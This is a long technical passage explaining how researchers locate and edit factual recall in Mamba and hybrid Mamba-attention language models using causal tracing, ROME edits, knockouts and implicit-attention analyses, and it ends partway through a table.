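As in GPT, part of the late effect is guaranteed, because the final vector of the prompt's last word determines the answer. Some effect at the subject's tokens in the early layers is also guaranteed, because the swap makes the runs initially differ only at those tokens.

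In Mamba, restoring the subject's last token had a strong effect until around layer 46. After that, the effect was negligible, and restoring the prompt's last token brought back the whole answer. The change was abrupt, and Sharma and colleagues found it sharper in Mamba than in Pythia. The swap doesn't guarantee this pattern. Through the middle layers, the effect could have remained spread over the subject's whole name or moved on to the next words, and the shift to the prompt's last token could have come earlier or later.

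The full recovery after layer 46 is more informative than the late site itself. The remaining 18 or so blocks still have recurrent states from the sentence about Pelé, yet the model assigns "basketball" its original probability. Those blocks apparently need no further information about the subject from earlier tokens.

### No state that acts only at the early site

The three states inside the block did not divide the work as attention and MLPs do:

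| Restored state | Effect at the early site | Effect at the late site |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba block output $o$ | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba state-space output $s$ | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba gate $g$ | Very weak | Weaker still |
| Pythia MLP output | Strong | Weak |

Mamba's state-space output behaves like attention in GPT, but nothing in Mamba behaves like GPT's MLPs. As expected, the gate has more effect at the early site than at the late site, but its effect at the early site is still very small.

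Much of this may come from the multiplication inside the block, which can make the joint effect strong even when the separate effects are weak. Suppose one entry of $s$ and one of $g$ are both 5 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, so their product falls from 25 to 1. Restoring either entry alone raises the product to 5, which recovers 4/24, or 17 per cent, of the gap, while restoring both recovers all of it.

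Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of $s$ and $g$ from the effect of $o$ and attributed the substantial remainder at the early site to the output matrix $W_o$. But $W_o$ is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring $s$ and $g$ together restores $o$ exactly. In the example, the remainder would be 67 per cent even if $W_o$ only copied its input. The result is better evidence that the gate and the state-space output work jointly at the early site than that $W_o$ has a special role there.

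### Blocking one path at a time

Meng and colleagues had confirmed the role of GPT's MLPs by restoring the stream while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Sharma and colleagues adapted this check to Mamba:

1. In the corrupted run, record $s$ at the chosen token in every layer.
2. Start the corrupted run again and restore the residual stream at that token in one layer.
3. Hold $s$ at that token to its corrupted values, so that the state-space path can't respond to the restored vector.
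4. Measure how much smaller the indirect effect is than without the block.

They then did the same for $g$ and $o$. The block only stops the chosen token from building on the restored vector, so later tokens can still take in that vector through their own state-space layers.

At the subject's last token, blocking any of the three states substantially reduced the effect of restoring layers before about 27 or 28. Blocking $o$ reduced it most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. At the prompt's last token, blocking $o$ or $s$ reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50, just after the handover.

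The same check separates the components more cleanly in transformers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied it to GPT-J. Restoring the earliest attention outputs at the subject's last token also had a strong effect, but blocking attention at that token hardly changed the results. The paper concludes that this early attention probably helps GPT-J recognise names that span several tokens, and that attention is not decisive in recalling the fact.

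Such a separation is unlikely in Mamba because it multiplies $s$ by $g$, and corrupting either factor is enough to spoil the product. This explains how $s$ can be necessary at the early site even though restoring it alone achieves little. $o$ ranks first, as expected, because blocking it also blocks $s$ and $g$. Comparing $g$ with $s$ is more useful because neither includes the other. In that comparison, the gate $g$ has a somewhat larger role at the early site, which is the closest Mamba comes to the separation in GPT.

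### Editing facts in three matrices

An edit to the model's weights provides a different test of a location. Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME) to change a single fact in one of GPT's MLPs. ROME treats a matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. To make a model answer that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, it takes the matrix's input at the last token of his name as the key $k_*$. Gradient descent then finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. In its simplest form, the edit adds

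$$\Delta=\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

to the matrix. The edited matrix maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ and treats any key at right angles to $k_*$ as before. ROME also uses statistics about other keys to protect them better than this simple version would.

Sharma and colleagues edited $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ separately at each layer, using the first 2,000 cases in CounterFact, a dataset of nearly 22,000 false facts to insert. They scored the edits in three ways:

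- Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one.
- Generalisation is the same measure on reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of similar subjects, such as Joe Biden, for which the correct answer stays more probable than the inserted one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 have a harmonic mean of 0.66 but an ordinary mean of 0.78. An edit can pass the efficacy test even if the model would output neither the old answer nor the new one, because the test only compares the probabilities of those two answers.

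The paper plots its scores by layer without printing the values. All three matrices allowed high overall scores somewhere in the early-to-middle layers, with these differences:

| Edited matrix | What it feeds | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $W_a$ | State-space path | Poor generalisation in early layers |
| $W_g$ | Gate | Sudden drops in middle layers, and a decline after about layer 43 |
| $W_o$ | Block output | A decline after about layer 43 |

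Edits to $W_o$ had the best overall score and generalised better than the others. The paper's account of $W_a$ differs slightly from the one on its project page, which gives the problem in early layers as specificity rather than generalisation.

In the trace of the separate states, the gate's small effect is concentrated at the subject's last token, which might have suggested editing $W_g$. Sharma and colleagues instead cite the stronger effect of $o$ as a reason why editing $W_o$ succeeds. But $W_o$ has an advantage regardless of where the fact is stored, because its output goes straight into the residual stream. An edit to $W_o$ can write almost any vector there, while a new gate value still has to pass through the multiplication and then through $W_o$. The matrix also has the same position in its block as the MLP matrix for which Meng and colleagues designed ROME.

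### Whether a trace predicts where edits work

Causal tracing had already failed to predict where facts are easiest to edit in a transformer. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) measured the indirect effect of restoring the MLPs around a layer and the success of a ROME edit at that layer. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. It would have been positive if edits worked best where the fact was stored.

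They also tried to predict edit success across nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and adding the trace result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, where an edit at the subject's token cannot affect the answer. That one failure probably accounts for most of the variance that the choice of layer explains. Success varied little among the other layers, so a trace had little to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hase and colleagues report that the result held for other editing methods, metrics, models and datasets.

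In one variant of the task, causal tracing results were related to editing success. The noise stayed on the subject and the model was edited to give the correct answer anyway, which is close to what causal tracing does. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Sharma and colleagues compare averages over many facts rather than matching each fact's trace with its own edit, so the Mamba edits don't repeat this test. The traces and edits do partly agree about depth. Edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ get worse after about layer 43, close to layer 46, where restoring the subject's last token stops having an effect. A new value written at that token in a later layer comes too late to change the answer. So the trace helped identify layers where editing would fail, but was a poor guide to which of the three matrices to edit.

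Results averaged over layers can also look misleadingly good. Park and Jo, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared average trace effects with average edit success across the layers of two models that predict words in any order. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers well past those the trace had identified. An edit can write a vector that the model would never produce by itself, which may be why it succeeds where restoring a natural activation has little effect.

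### Reading a relation with a linear map

Sharma and colleagues also compared how Mamba and Pythia get from a subject to an answer. Earlier work on transformers had found that, for some relations, a single linear map could replace the step that extracts the requested fact from the subject's vector. If $x$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer and $F$ is the rest of the model's computation for relation $r$, the approximation is

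$$F(x,r)\approx\beta J x+b$$

The matrix $J$ is the average Jacobian over five examples, reduced to a lower rank. The vector $b$ is the average of what $Jx$ leaves unexplained in those examples, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The layer, the rank and $\beta$ are selected by a search. The test measures faithfulness, the share of facts that the map gets right when it replaces the model's computation.

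In Mamba, faithfulness exceeded 50 per cent for 10 of 26 factual relations, compared with 11 in Pythia. Both models did badly on relations with many possible answers. The similar totals suggest that facts are about equally easy to extract from the two architectures, but the 50 per cent threshold is easier to reach for some relations than others. If a relation has only two possible answers, guessing gets about half the facts right, so the paper also plots a guessing baseline.

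The linear map also failed for most relations in both Mamba and Pythia. The test therefore shows similar limits as well as successes in the two models, and it leaves most of the extraction step unexplained in each.

### Left-to-right prediction as the cause of the early site

Because of these similarities, Sharma and colleagues propose that the early site comes from the training task and not from the architecture. A model that processes text from left to right can't identify "Michael Jordan" until it reaches "Jordan". The end of the name is therefore the first point at which it can recall facts about him and use them to predict the following words. Sharma and colleagues expect future left-to-right architectures to show the same pattern.

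The hypothesis explains why recall happens at the subject's last token, but doesn't predict which component does it. The component varies even among transformers with the same training task. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 left-to-right transformers. The early effect was generally at the subject's last token. In GPT and LLaMA models it was mostly in the MLPs, but Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen also had strong effects in early attention.

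They then restored the stream while blocking the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated. The last two columns give the resulting drop in the indirect effect:

| Model | Component with the strongest early effect | Attention blocked | MLP blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.32% | 69.52% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.82% | 89.40% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.25% | 83.55% |
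| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.14% | 83.60% |

Blocking attention had little effect in the two models where restoring it had the largest effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that this kind of block doesn't fully suppress attention, because information can take other routes. In a further test, they set each component's output at the subject's last token to zero for five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's 50 most probable words were related to the subject. Removing attention in early layers lowered this count substantially in the Qwen models, from which Choe and colleagues infer that those models store many of their facts in attention.

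The explanation given for GPT-J would fit all three results without requiring that conclusion. If early attention assembles the name and the MLPs then recall the facts, restoring attention gives the MLPs the name they need, and removing it leaves them without it. Blocking attention has little effect once the restored stream already contains the name.

When Choe and colleagues repeated the trace with 100 single-token names, which need no assembly, Qwen still relied more on early attention than GPT did. This counts against this account. They found that the models' MLP sizes, numbers of attention heads, types of attention and vocabularies didn't explain the difference. Since transformers themselves differ in this way, Mamba's lack of an MLP-like component at the early site isn't strong evidence that it recalls facts in a fundamentally different way.

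All 17 models process text from left to right, so comparing them can't show whether the reading direction causes the early site. Masked diffusion language models allow that test because they learn to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. In these models, the first token of a name can take in the rest of the name, which removes the bottleneck that the hypothesis depends on. Park and Jo still found the strongest early MLP effect at the subject's last token in four of the five masked diffusion models they traced.

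This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than four models would suggest, because several began as left-to-right models and could have inherited the site:

| Masked diffusion model | Starting weights | Strongest early effect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | None, trained from scratch | Last subject token |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | LLaDA-8B | Last subject token |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, left-to-right | Last subject token |
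| DiffuLLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B, left-to-right | Last subject token |
| DiffuGPT-m | GPT-2-medium, left-to-right | First subject token |

The two LLaDA models are the only ones not derived from a left-to-right model, and one of them is a further-trained version of the other. The evidence against the hypothesis therefore comes from a single training run, but it is still a clear counterexample to the claim that an early site at the end of the name requires left-to-right prediction.

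A weaker version of the hypothesis, that reading left to right makes the site sharper, fits the data better. Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by how confidently the model answered them. Across these thirds, the peak effect at the subject's last token was 17 to 31 per cent of the gap in LLaDA, compared with 65 to 86 per cent in LLaMA-3-8B, a left-to-right model of the same size. In Dream, which started from Qwen, it was 34 to 53 per cent, compared with 69 to 77 per cent in Qwen itself. The differences remained when they compared facts on which the paired models were equally confident.

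Redundancy could explain this weakening. If every token of a name can represent the whole name, restoring one token leaves the others corrupted. Dream's smaller loss relative to Qwen would then be a lasting effect of its earlier left-to-right training, though two pairs of models are too few to establish this.

DiffuGPT-m is also suggestive, since its strongest effect was at the first token of the name even though the model started from GPT-2. Edits to the model still worked best at the last token, with an efficacy of 0.91 compared with 0.62 at the first. Park and Jo chose the layers for those edits by testing the last token, which gave that token some advantage.

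LLaDA has transformer layers like LLaMA's but doesn't predict text from left to right. Mamba reads from left to right, as GPT does, but has no transformer layers. Both have an early site, so neither transformer layers nor left-to-right prediction is necessary for one, though either might be sufficient. Both kinds of model learn from text in which a name usually comes before the facts about it, and that order could also favour recall at the end of the name. A model trained to predict text from right to left would help separate these explanations. It would finish reading a name at the name's first token, so the early site should move there if reading direction determines its location.

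## Blocking information between tokens in Mamba

Causal tracing showed that Mamba depends on the end of a subject's name in its early-to-middle layers and on the end of the prompt in its late layers, but not how information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. A knockout, which blocks the connection between two tokens, can test this.

In a transformer, blocking information from an earlier token $k$ to a token $q$ takes one change per attention head. The head turns its scores for pairs of tokens into weights that add up to 1. Setting the score between $q$ and $k$ to −∞ makes that weight exactly zero, and the other weights increase to keep the total at 1. Nothing from $k$ then reaches $q$ directly through that head. Mamba's state-space layer has no pairwise scores to change, because it blends earlier tokens into one memory.

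### Unrolling the recurrence

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, showed how to recover attention-like weights from the recurrence. For one channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's input, the layer computes

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $y_t$ is the output and $h_t$ is the recurrent memory (not the residual stream, as in earlier formulas). $A_t$ controls how much of the old memory survives, $B_t$ how much of the input enters, and $C_t$ how the layer reads the result. The memory starts empty, so the first three steps are

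$$h_1=B_1x_1,\qquad h_2=A_2B_1x_1+B_2x_2,\qquad h_3=A_3A_2B_1x_1+A_3B_2x_2+B_3x_3$$

Continuing the pattern and multiplying by $C_t$ gives a weighted sum over the current token and all earlier ones:

$$y_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,j}\,x_j,\qquad \alpha_{t,j}=C_t\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t}A_k\Big)B_j$$

Suppose that $A$ is always 0.5, $B$ and $C$ are 1, and the inputs are 1, 2 and 4. The memory goes from 1 to 2.5 to 5.25, so $y_3=5.25$. The unrolled sum gives the same result:

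| Token | Input | Weight in $y_3$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Deleting the first token's term lowers $y_3$ to 5 and leaves $y_2$ at 2.5, so it cuts only the edge from token 1 to token 3. Setting $x_1$ to zero would lower $y_3$ to 5 and would also lower $y_2$ to 2.

Unlike a transformer's attention weights, these weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. In this example they add up to 1.75. The weight between two tokens also depends on every token in between, because each of those sets its own $A_k$. Deleting token 2's term therefore removes its direct contribution to $y_3$, but token 2 still affects how much token 1 contributes. Mamba also has far more sets of weights, because each channel has its own. Ali and colleagues count 384 channels per layer in a small Vision Mamba model, compared with 3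 attention heads in a similar transformer.

### How the convolution gets around the cut

Mamba's short convolution mixes up to three earlier tokens into each token's vector, and SiLU transforms the result, so the input $x_t$ is not the token's own vector.

If we ignore SiLU and assume the convolution adds half of the previous token's original value to each token, then original values of 1, 1.5 and 3.25 give the recurrence the inputs 1, 2 and 4, as before. Token 1 now contributes 0.25 to $y_3$ through $x_1$ and another 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through $x_2$, which contains half of token 1's value. Deleting $\alpha_{3,1}$ removes only the first 0.25, while removing token 1 completely would lower $y_3$ to 4.75.

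SiLU makes it harder to subtract the rest because it is nonlinear, so $x_2$ no longer splits into a separate part from each token. In an appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma and colleagues subtracted only a single term of the unrolled sum and found that Mamba-2.8b could often still use information from the blocked token when copying text or recalling facts.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, found a case in which the convolution carried almost all the information between tokens. They trained small Mamba models on sequences of numbers in which two "anchor" numbers specified the operation to apply to the number just before them. Zeroing all the state-space weights from these three tokens to later ones hardly changed the output. But when they replaced the later tokens' vectors just after the convolution with those from a sequence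 with a different anchor pair, the model nearly always gave the answer for that other pair.

The task favours the convolution because the three important tokens are next to each other. But the convolution's reach also grows with depth. Chen and colleagues note that two layers can carry information six tokens forward without the recurrence. At the same rate of three tokens per layer, nine layers could carry it 27 tokens, which is longer than many factual prompts. A trained language model may not use this route over such distances.

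Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the unrolled weights to the rest of the block. SiLU multiplies its input $u$ by $\text{sigmoid}(u)$, so for a given prompt it amounts to multiplying each entry by a known number. The gate does the same to the state-space output. This gives one matrix from the original tokens to the output of each channel:

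$$H=W\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

$M$ contains the convolution's weights, $Z$ the SiLU factors, $\alpha$ the recurrence weights and $W$ the gate factors. In the example above, with no SiLU or gate, $H_{3,1}$ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so zeroing it gives the correct 4.75. Zeroing entries of $H$ would therefore block the direct route through the convolution, but the blocked token would still influence the factors in $Z$ and $\alpha$ at neighbouring positions. Zimerman and colleagues developed $H$ for attribution maps, which estimate how much each input token mattered to an output.

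### Replacing a token's input with an average

After the single-term cut failed, Sharma and colleagues blocked a token's information before the convolution. They replaced the vector that enters the convolution at that token with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The convolution and the memory then both receive an average token, so the original token's information no longer leaks through. The disadvantage is that the replacement blocks this information from all later tokens at once, like setting $x_1$ to zero in the example.

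They ran this on 700 facts from six relations, blocking ten layers at a time, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

| Tokens blocked | Where the probability fell | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens outside the subject | Early-middle layers, by up to 50% | Mamba passes on what the prompt is asking |
| All subject tokens | Early layers | Mamba assembles the name |
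| All subject tokens | Layers 43 to 48 | Mamba sends facts about the subject to later tokens |
| Subject's last token only | Around layers 20 and 21 | The name must be complete by then |

The dip at layers 43 to 48 is the most convincing of these results because it agrees with a different intervention. In the causal trace, restoring the subject's last token stopped having an effect at about layer 46, nearly the same depth at which the blocking experiment shows information leaving the subject.

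Blocking only the subject's last token also lowered the probability at that depth, but by less. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the last token doesn't always carry the whole name. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the tokens in "Eiffel" identify the subject better than "Tower" does.

The 50 per cent figure is harder to interpret because replacing every token outside the subject with an average, in ten layers, is a large disturbance, and no control shows how much damage a meaningless change of the same size would do. The method also can't isolate what the last token of the prompt receives. If blocking the subject lowers the probability, the information may have reached the last token directly or through the words in between.

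### Cutting single edges into the last token

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to blocking single edges between tokens. In Mamba-1, the original design, they set $\alpha_{t,j}$ to zero in all channels of a layer. Mamba-2 has a simpler state-space layer that is mathematically a form of attention without the softmax, so its weights have a more direct meaning. The standard Mamba-2 code never computes these weights, so the researchers rewrote the layer to delete individual weights.

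They tested both designs in three sizes each, from 130 million to nearly 3 billion parameters, along with Falcon Mamba 7B, which follows the Mamba-1 design. For comparison, they ran the same test on GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The main experiments used 672 CounterFact facts that all the compared models completed correctly. In each run, they blocked direct information flow from one source to the prompt's last token over nine consecutive layers.

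In every model family, cutting off the subject did clear damage in the late-intermediate layers, about 70 per cent of the way through the network. In a 64-layer Mamba, that is about layer 45, which agrees with the dip that Sharma and colleagues found. The other sources had different effects in different architectures:

| Source cut off from the last token | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 and Falcon Mamba | Mamba-2 |
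|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words | Large drop in the earliest layers, then fading | Drop in late layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in late layers, then a rise |
| First token of the prompt | Large drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| The last token itself | Little effect | Probability rises to nearly 1 in the final layers | Little effect |

Nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models also depended on the first token, especially in their final layers. This is probably a side effect of softmax, which makes attention weights add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token. Mamba's weights can all be close to zero, so it doesn't need such a token.

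The difference in the relation words may partly be an artefact of the method. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the words "is owned" come just before the last token, within reach of the convolution. Endy and colleagues do not block the convolution. They list it with the gate among the token-independent operations that a knockout cannot explain, although it mixes neighbouring tokens. So when they block information from the relation words in Mamba's early layers, the last token can still receive it through the convolution. GPT-2 has no convolution, so the same knockout there removes the direct route entirely.

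This could also explain an apparent conflict between two findings. Sharma and colleagues found that Mamba relies on words outside the subject in its early-middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found little dependence on the relation there. The average-replacement method blocks the convolution, while the edge cut does not. It also blocks information from passing from one relation word to the next, which an edge cut into the last token still allows. Repeating the edge cuts with the matrix $H$ would show how much of the difference comes from the convolution.

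The leak is probably smaller for the subject, which is often further from the end of the prompt. Endy and colleagues argue that their simple implementation works, on the grounds that it reproduces the pattern known from transformers. This reasonably supports the subject result, particularly as the blocking method that does cover the convolution gave the same depth.

### The jump to near certainty

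The strangest result, in the last row of the table, is that blocking the last token from itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Using smaller windows of layers, Endy and colleagues traced the rise in the 2.8-billion-parameter model to its last layer. They leave the explanation to future work.

The cut removes one of the terms that the layer adds, but the last token keeps its residual stream and its gate. If that term normally lowers the model's confidence, removing it would make every prediction more extreme, whether right or wrong. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because it used only facts that the models already got right, so anything that sharpened the predictions would have raised the probability of the correct answer. Running the same cut on facts that Mamba gets wrong would test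 this. If the probabilities of the wrong answers also rose to nearly 1, the effect would have nothing to do with recalling facts.

### Fast and slow channels

Endy and colleagues also introduced a feature knockout, which cuts an edge in only some of a layer's channels. Each channel has its own rate of forgetting, set partly by learned weights and partly by the tokens. They ranked the channels by the learned part, then blocked information from the subject to the last token in either the slowest-forgetting or the fastest-forgetting third.

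Cutting the slow third of the channels had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fast third had little or none. Much of this follows from how quickly the channels forget. A channel that keeps 90 per cent of its memory at each token still has 35 per cent of it after ten tokens, whereas one that keeps half has 0.1 per cent, so the fast channels have almost nothing from the subject left to cut. The result isn't completely guaranteed, because the current token can also slow the forgetting. The test also identifies a minority of channels that seem to carry most of the subject's information.

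Window size matters in small models. Nine layers make up 37.5 per cent of the smallest Mamba, and blocking information across that many did much more damage there than in larger models. With smaller windows, the smallest model's pattern looked more like the larger models'.

### Names that enter the memory one token late

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the parts of a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters that work out which name completes a sentence. A typical prompt names three friends, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, in its first sentence and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the name that has not been repeated. The model completed about 96 per cent of these prompts correctly.

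The researchers made corrupted prompts by changing a name so that the answer changed, then fed each layer the corrupted input at one token at a time. Layers 0 and 39 (counting from 0) had the largest effects. Performance also fell most when the researchers set the output of either of these layers to zero.

To find out which layers move names between tokens, the researchers blocked the convolution as well as the recurrence. They fed the convolution input from the corrupted prompt at every position, so that the memory also received only corrupted information about earlier tokens. After blocking every layer this way, they unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set of unblocked layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of them, so layer 0 seems to mostly process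 each token on its own.

This method is similar to average replacement, but the replacement comes from a real prompt with the same wording. It therefore has the advantage of preserving whatever the two prompts have in common and blocking only the information that determines the choice of name.

The weights of the convolution in layer 39 divide into slices, one for the current token and one for each earlier token in its range. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso corrupted the slices separately and found that the important one was the slice for the previous token, at the position just after a name. The convolution therefore shifts the name forward by one token before the recurrence stores it, but they don't know why it does this.

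They confirmed this by changing the stored names. For each name and position, they took the recurrence's input at the token after the name and averaged it over 50 to 100 prompts. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer to the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the three name positions in the first sentence, but much less so with those of the repeated names in the second. This suggests that earlier layers had already marked the repeats.

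An edge cut on $\alpha$ would attribute this effect to the wrong token. Cutting the edge from "Lucas" to the last token in layer 39 would not block the name's information, because that information enters the memory at the following word. If the same delay occurs in the layers that recall facts, some of the subject's influence in Mamba Knockout would appear under the first relation word. This is speculative, because the evidence for the delay comes from one layer of one small model, on prompts whose names are all single tokens.

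Much of the toolkit needed little adaptation. Replacing a layer's input or output depends only on the residual stream, which Mamba shares with transformers. The new parts were the interventions inside the block, and a version of edge attribution patching that keeps token positions separate. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting every connection between layers at once:

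$$\text{effect}_{i\to j}\approx\big(\text{corrupted output}_i-\text{output}_i\big)\cdot\nabla\,\text{input}_j$$

The usual version sums the estimates over all tokens. Keeping them separate showed that layer 39 writes mainly to the last token. Removing layer 39's connections at all other tokens lowered the resulting circuit's accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

### Implicit attention in Vision Mamba

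Vision Mamba replaces the attention in a vision transformer with two state-space layers, one reading the image tokens forwards and the other backwards. Each direction has its own implicit attention matrix, and Ali and colleagues added the two matrices to get weights between all pairs of tokens.

The class token sits either in the middle of the sequence or at the end. Averaged over the test set, image tokens near it had more weight than those further away. Unlike a transformer, a model whose memory fades at each step has a built-in tendency to favor nearby tokens.

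To turn the weights into a map for one picture, Ali and colleagues averaged each layer's matrix over the channels, added the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, multiplied the matrices of all the layers together and took the class token's row. This is a version of attention rollout, an established method for transformers. They also tested the averaged weights without the multiplication, and an attribution method that uses gradients for the predicted class. The table gives the share of pixels that each map correctly classified as object or background:

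| Method | Vision Mamba | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 67.64% | 59.69% |
| Rollout | 71.01% | 66.84% |
| Attribution with gradients | 74.72% | 79.26% |

The maps are therefore about as useful for Vision Mamba as for a transformer, though Ali and colleagues caution against using these scores to call one model more explainable than another. Averaging over channels is riskier in Mamba because positive and negative weights can cancel. Two channels with weights of 1 and −1 for the same square would average to zero, even if both mattered.

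None of this decodes or overwrites an activation. No published study seems to apply the logit lens or causal tracing to Vision Mamba. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) reviews earlier work on interpreting Mamba in vision and describes attribution maps and research on high-norm tokens, but not the logit lens or causal tracing. A logit lens should be easy to run, since Vision Mamba has a residual stream and a class token. Knockouts would be harder than in language, because each edge exists in both reading directions and each direction has a convolution.

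The nearest intervention study is Kousar and Zia's own, on MambaVision, an image classifier that combines Mamba with attention. They replaced one block's output at a time with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For comparison, they made a change of the same size at the same place but shuffled its channels, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest model, replacing a block's output lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real replacement lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect a block whose content matters.

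Removing all the blocks of one type at once did far more damage than the shuffled version, so MambaVision's blocks do carry information as a group. But the single-block result shows why replacing a token's vector with the average needs a control, in language models too. Sharma and colleagues could add one by shuffling the channels of the difference between the token's vector and the average.

In all the Mamba blocks at once, Kousar and Zia also fixed $B$, $C$ and the step size that controls forgetting at their averages for each position, which made the implicit attention weights the same for every picture. This removed only 20 to 32 per cent of the Mamba blocks' contribution to accuracy, although the model also became more confident while making more mistakes. So most of the contribution in MambaVision doesn't depend on the weights adapting to the picture. If Vision Mamba works similarly,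 a map of its implicit attention could highlight the right object but show only a small part of how the model recognises it.

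## Swapping the recurrent memory in models that mix Mamba and attention layers

Many recent large models with Mamba layers, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, also contain a few attention layers. Nemotron-H-8B, for example, has 24 Mamba layers, 4 attention layers and 24 MLPs. Information from earlier tokens can reach the end of the prompt by two routes. An attention layer retrieves it from a cache with a separate entry for every earlier token, while a Mamba layer reads it from its recurrent memory. Restoring the residual stream at the prompt's last token can change what both kinds of layer retrieve, but it doesn't change the recurrent memory built from earlier tokens.

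Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found evidence for only one of these routes. When they switched off attention in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6, the models' accuracy at finding facts in a prompt fell to zero. Keeping 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. But the recurrent layers may also retrieve facts and need something that attention prepares to do so, in which case removing attention would disable both routes. Three studies from 2026 tested the recurrent memory more directly by swapping it between prompts.

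### A question that takes two lookups

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave models lists of 17 facts and asked questions that each require two of them. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the answer to "Where is the ball?" is "garden". The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to work out her name, which Kale and colleagues call the key, before it can look up her location.

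They first copied the last token's residual-stream vector from one prompt into a second prompt, in which Alice was somewhere else. If the vector carries the key, the model should answer with Alice's location in the second prompt. In Nemotron-H-8B, this effect was strongest just before layer 40, the last attention layer. In a version with arbitrary codes and numbers, attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of the rise in the answer's score.

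The Mamba layers before layer 40 helped carry the key. When the researchers replaced the outputs of three of these layers with outputs from a prompt whose key was Bob, the lookup of Alice fell to 10 per cent of its usual strength. When they replaced the outputs of three nearby Mamba layers instead, the lookup kept 72 per cent of its strength.

The results so far fit a simple division in which Mamba carries the key and attention retrieves the answer, except that some retrieval continued after layer 40 when the answers were places instead of numbers. Kale and colleagues took the vector from just before that layer and inserted it just after, so no attention layer could use the key. The model still slightly favoured Alice's location, but this preference disappeared when they held the outputs of the five remaining Mamba layers at their original values.

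### Exchanging the facts in memory

Those five layers can get a fact about Alice only from their own memory, from the short convolution or from what the stream already contains. In Mamba-2, the memory of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. Each token adds the matrix $B_t x_t^{\top}$ to the memory, which stores the value $x_t$ at the address $B_t$, while older entries fade. The current token's $C_t$ then acts as a query and gets back the values whose addresses match it. Suppose that Alice's address is (1, 0), Bob's is (0, 1), "garden" is (1, 0) and "kitchen" is (0, 1), with no fading. If Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, the memory is

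$$m=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the query (1, 0) returns "garden". If Alice and Bob trade places, the rows of the matrix trade places too, and the same query returns "kitchen".

Kale and colleagues made this exchange in real models, using three prompts:

| | Test prompt | Control memory | Exchanged memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's location | Garden | Garden | Kitchen |
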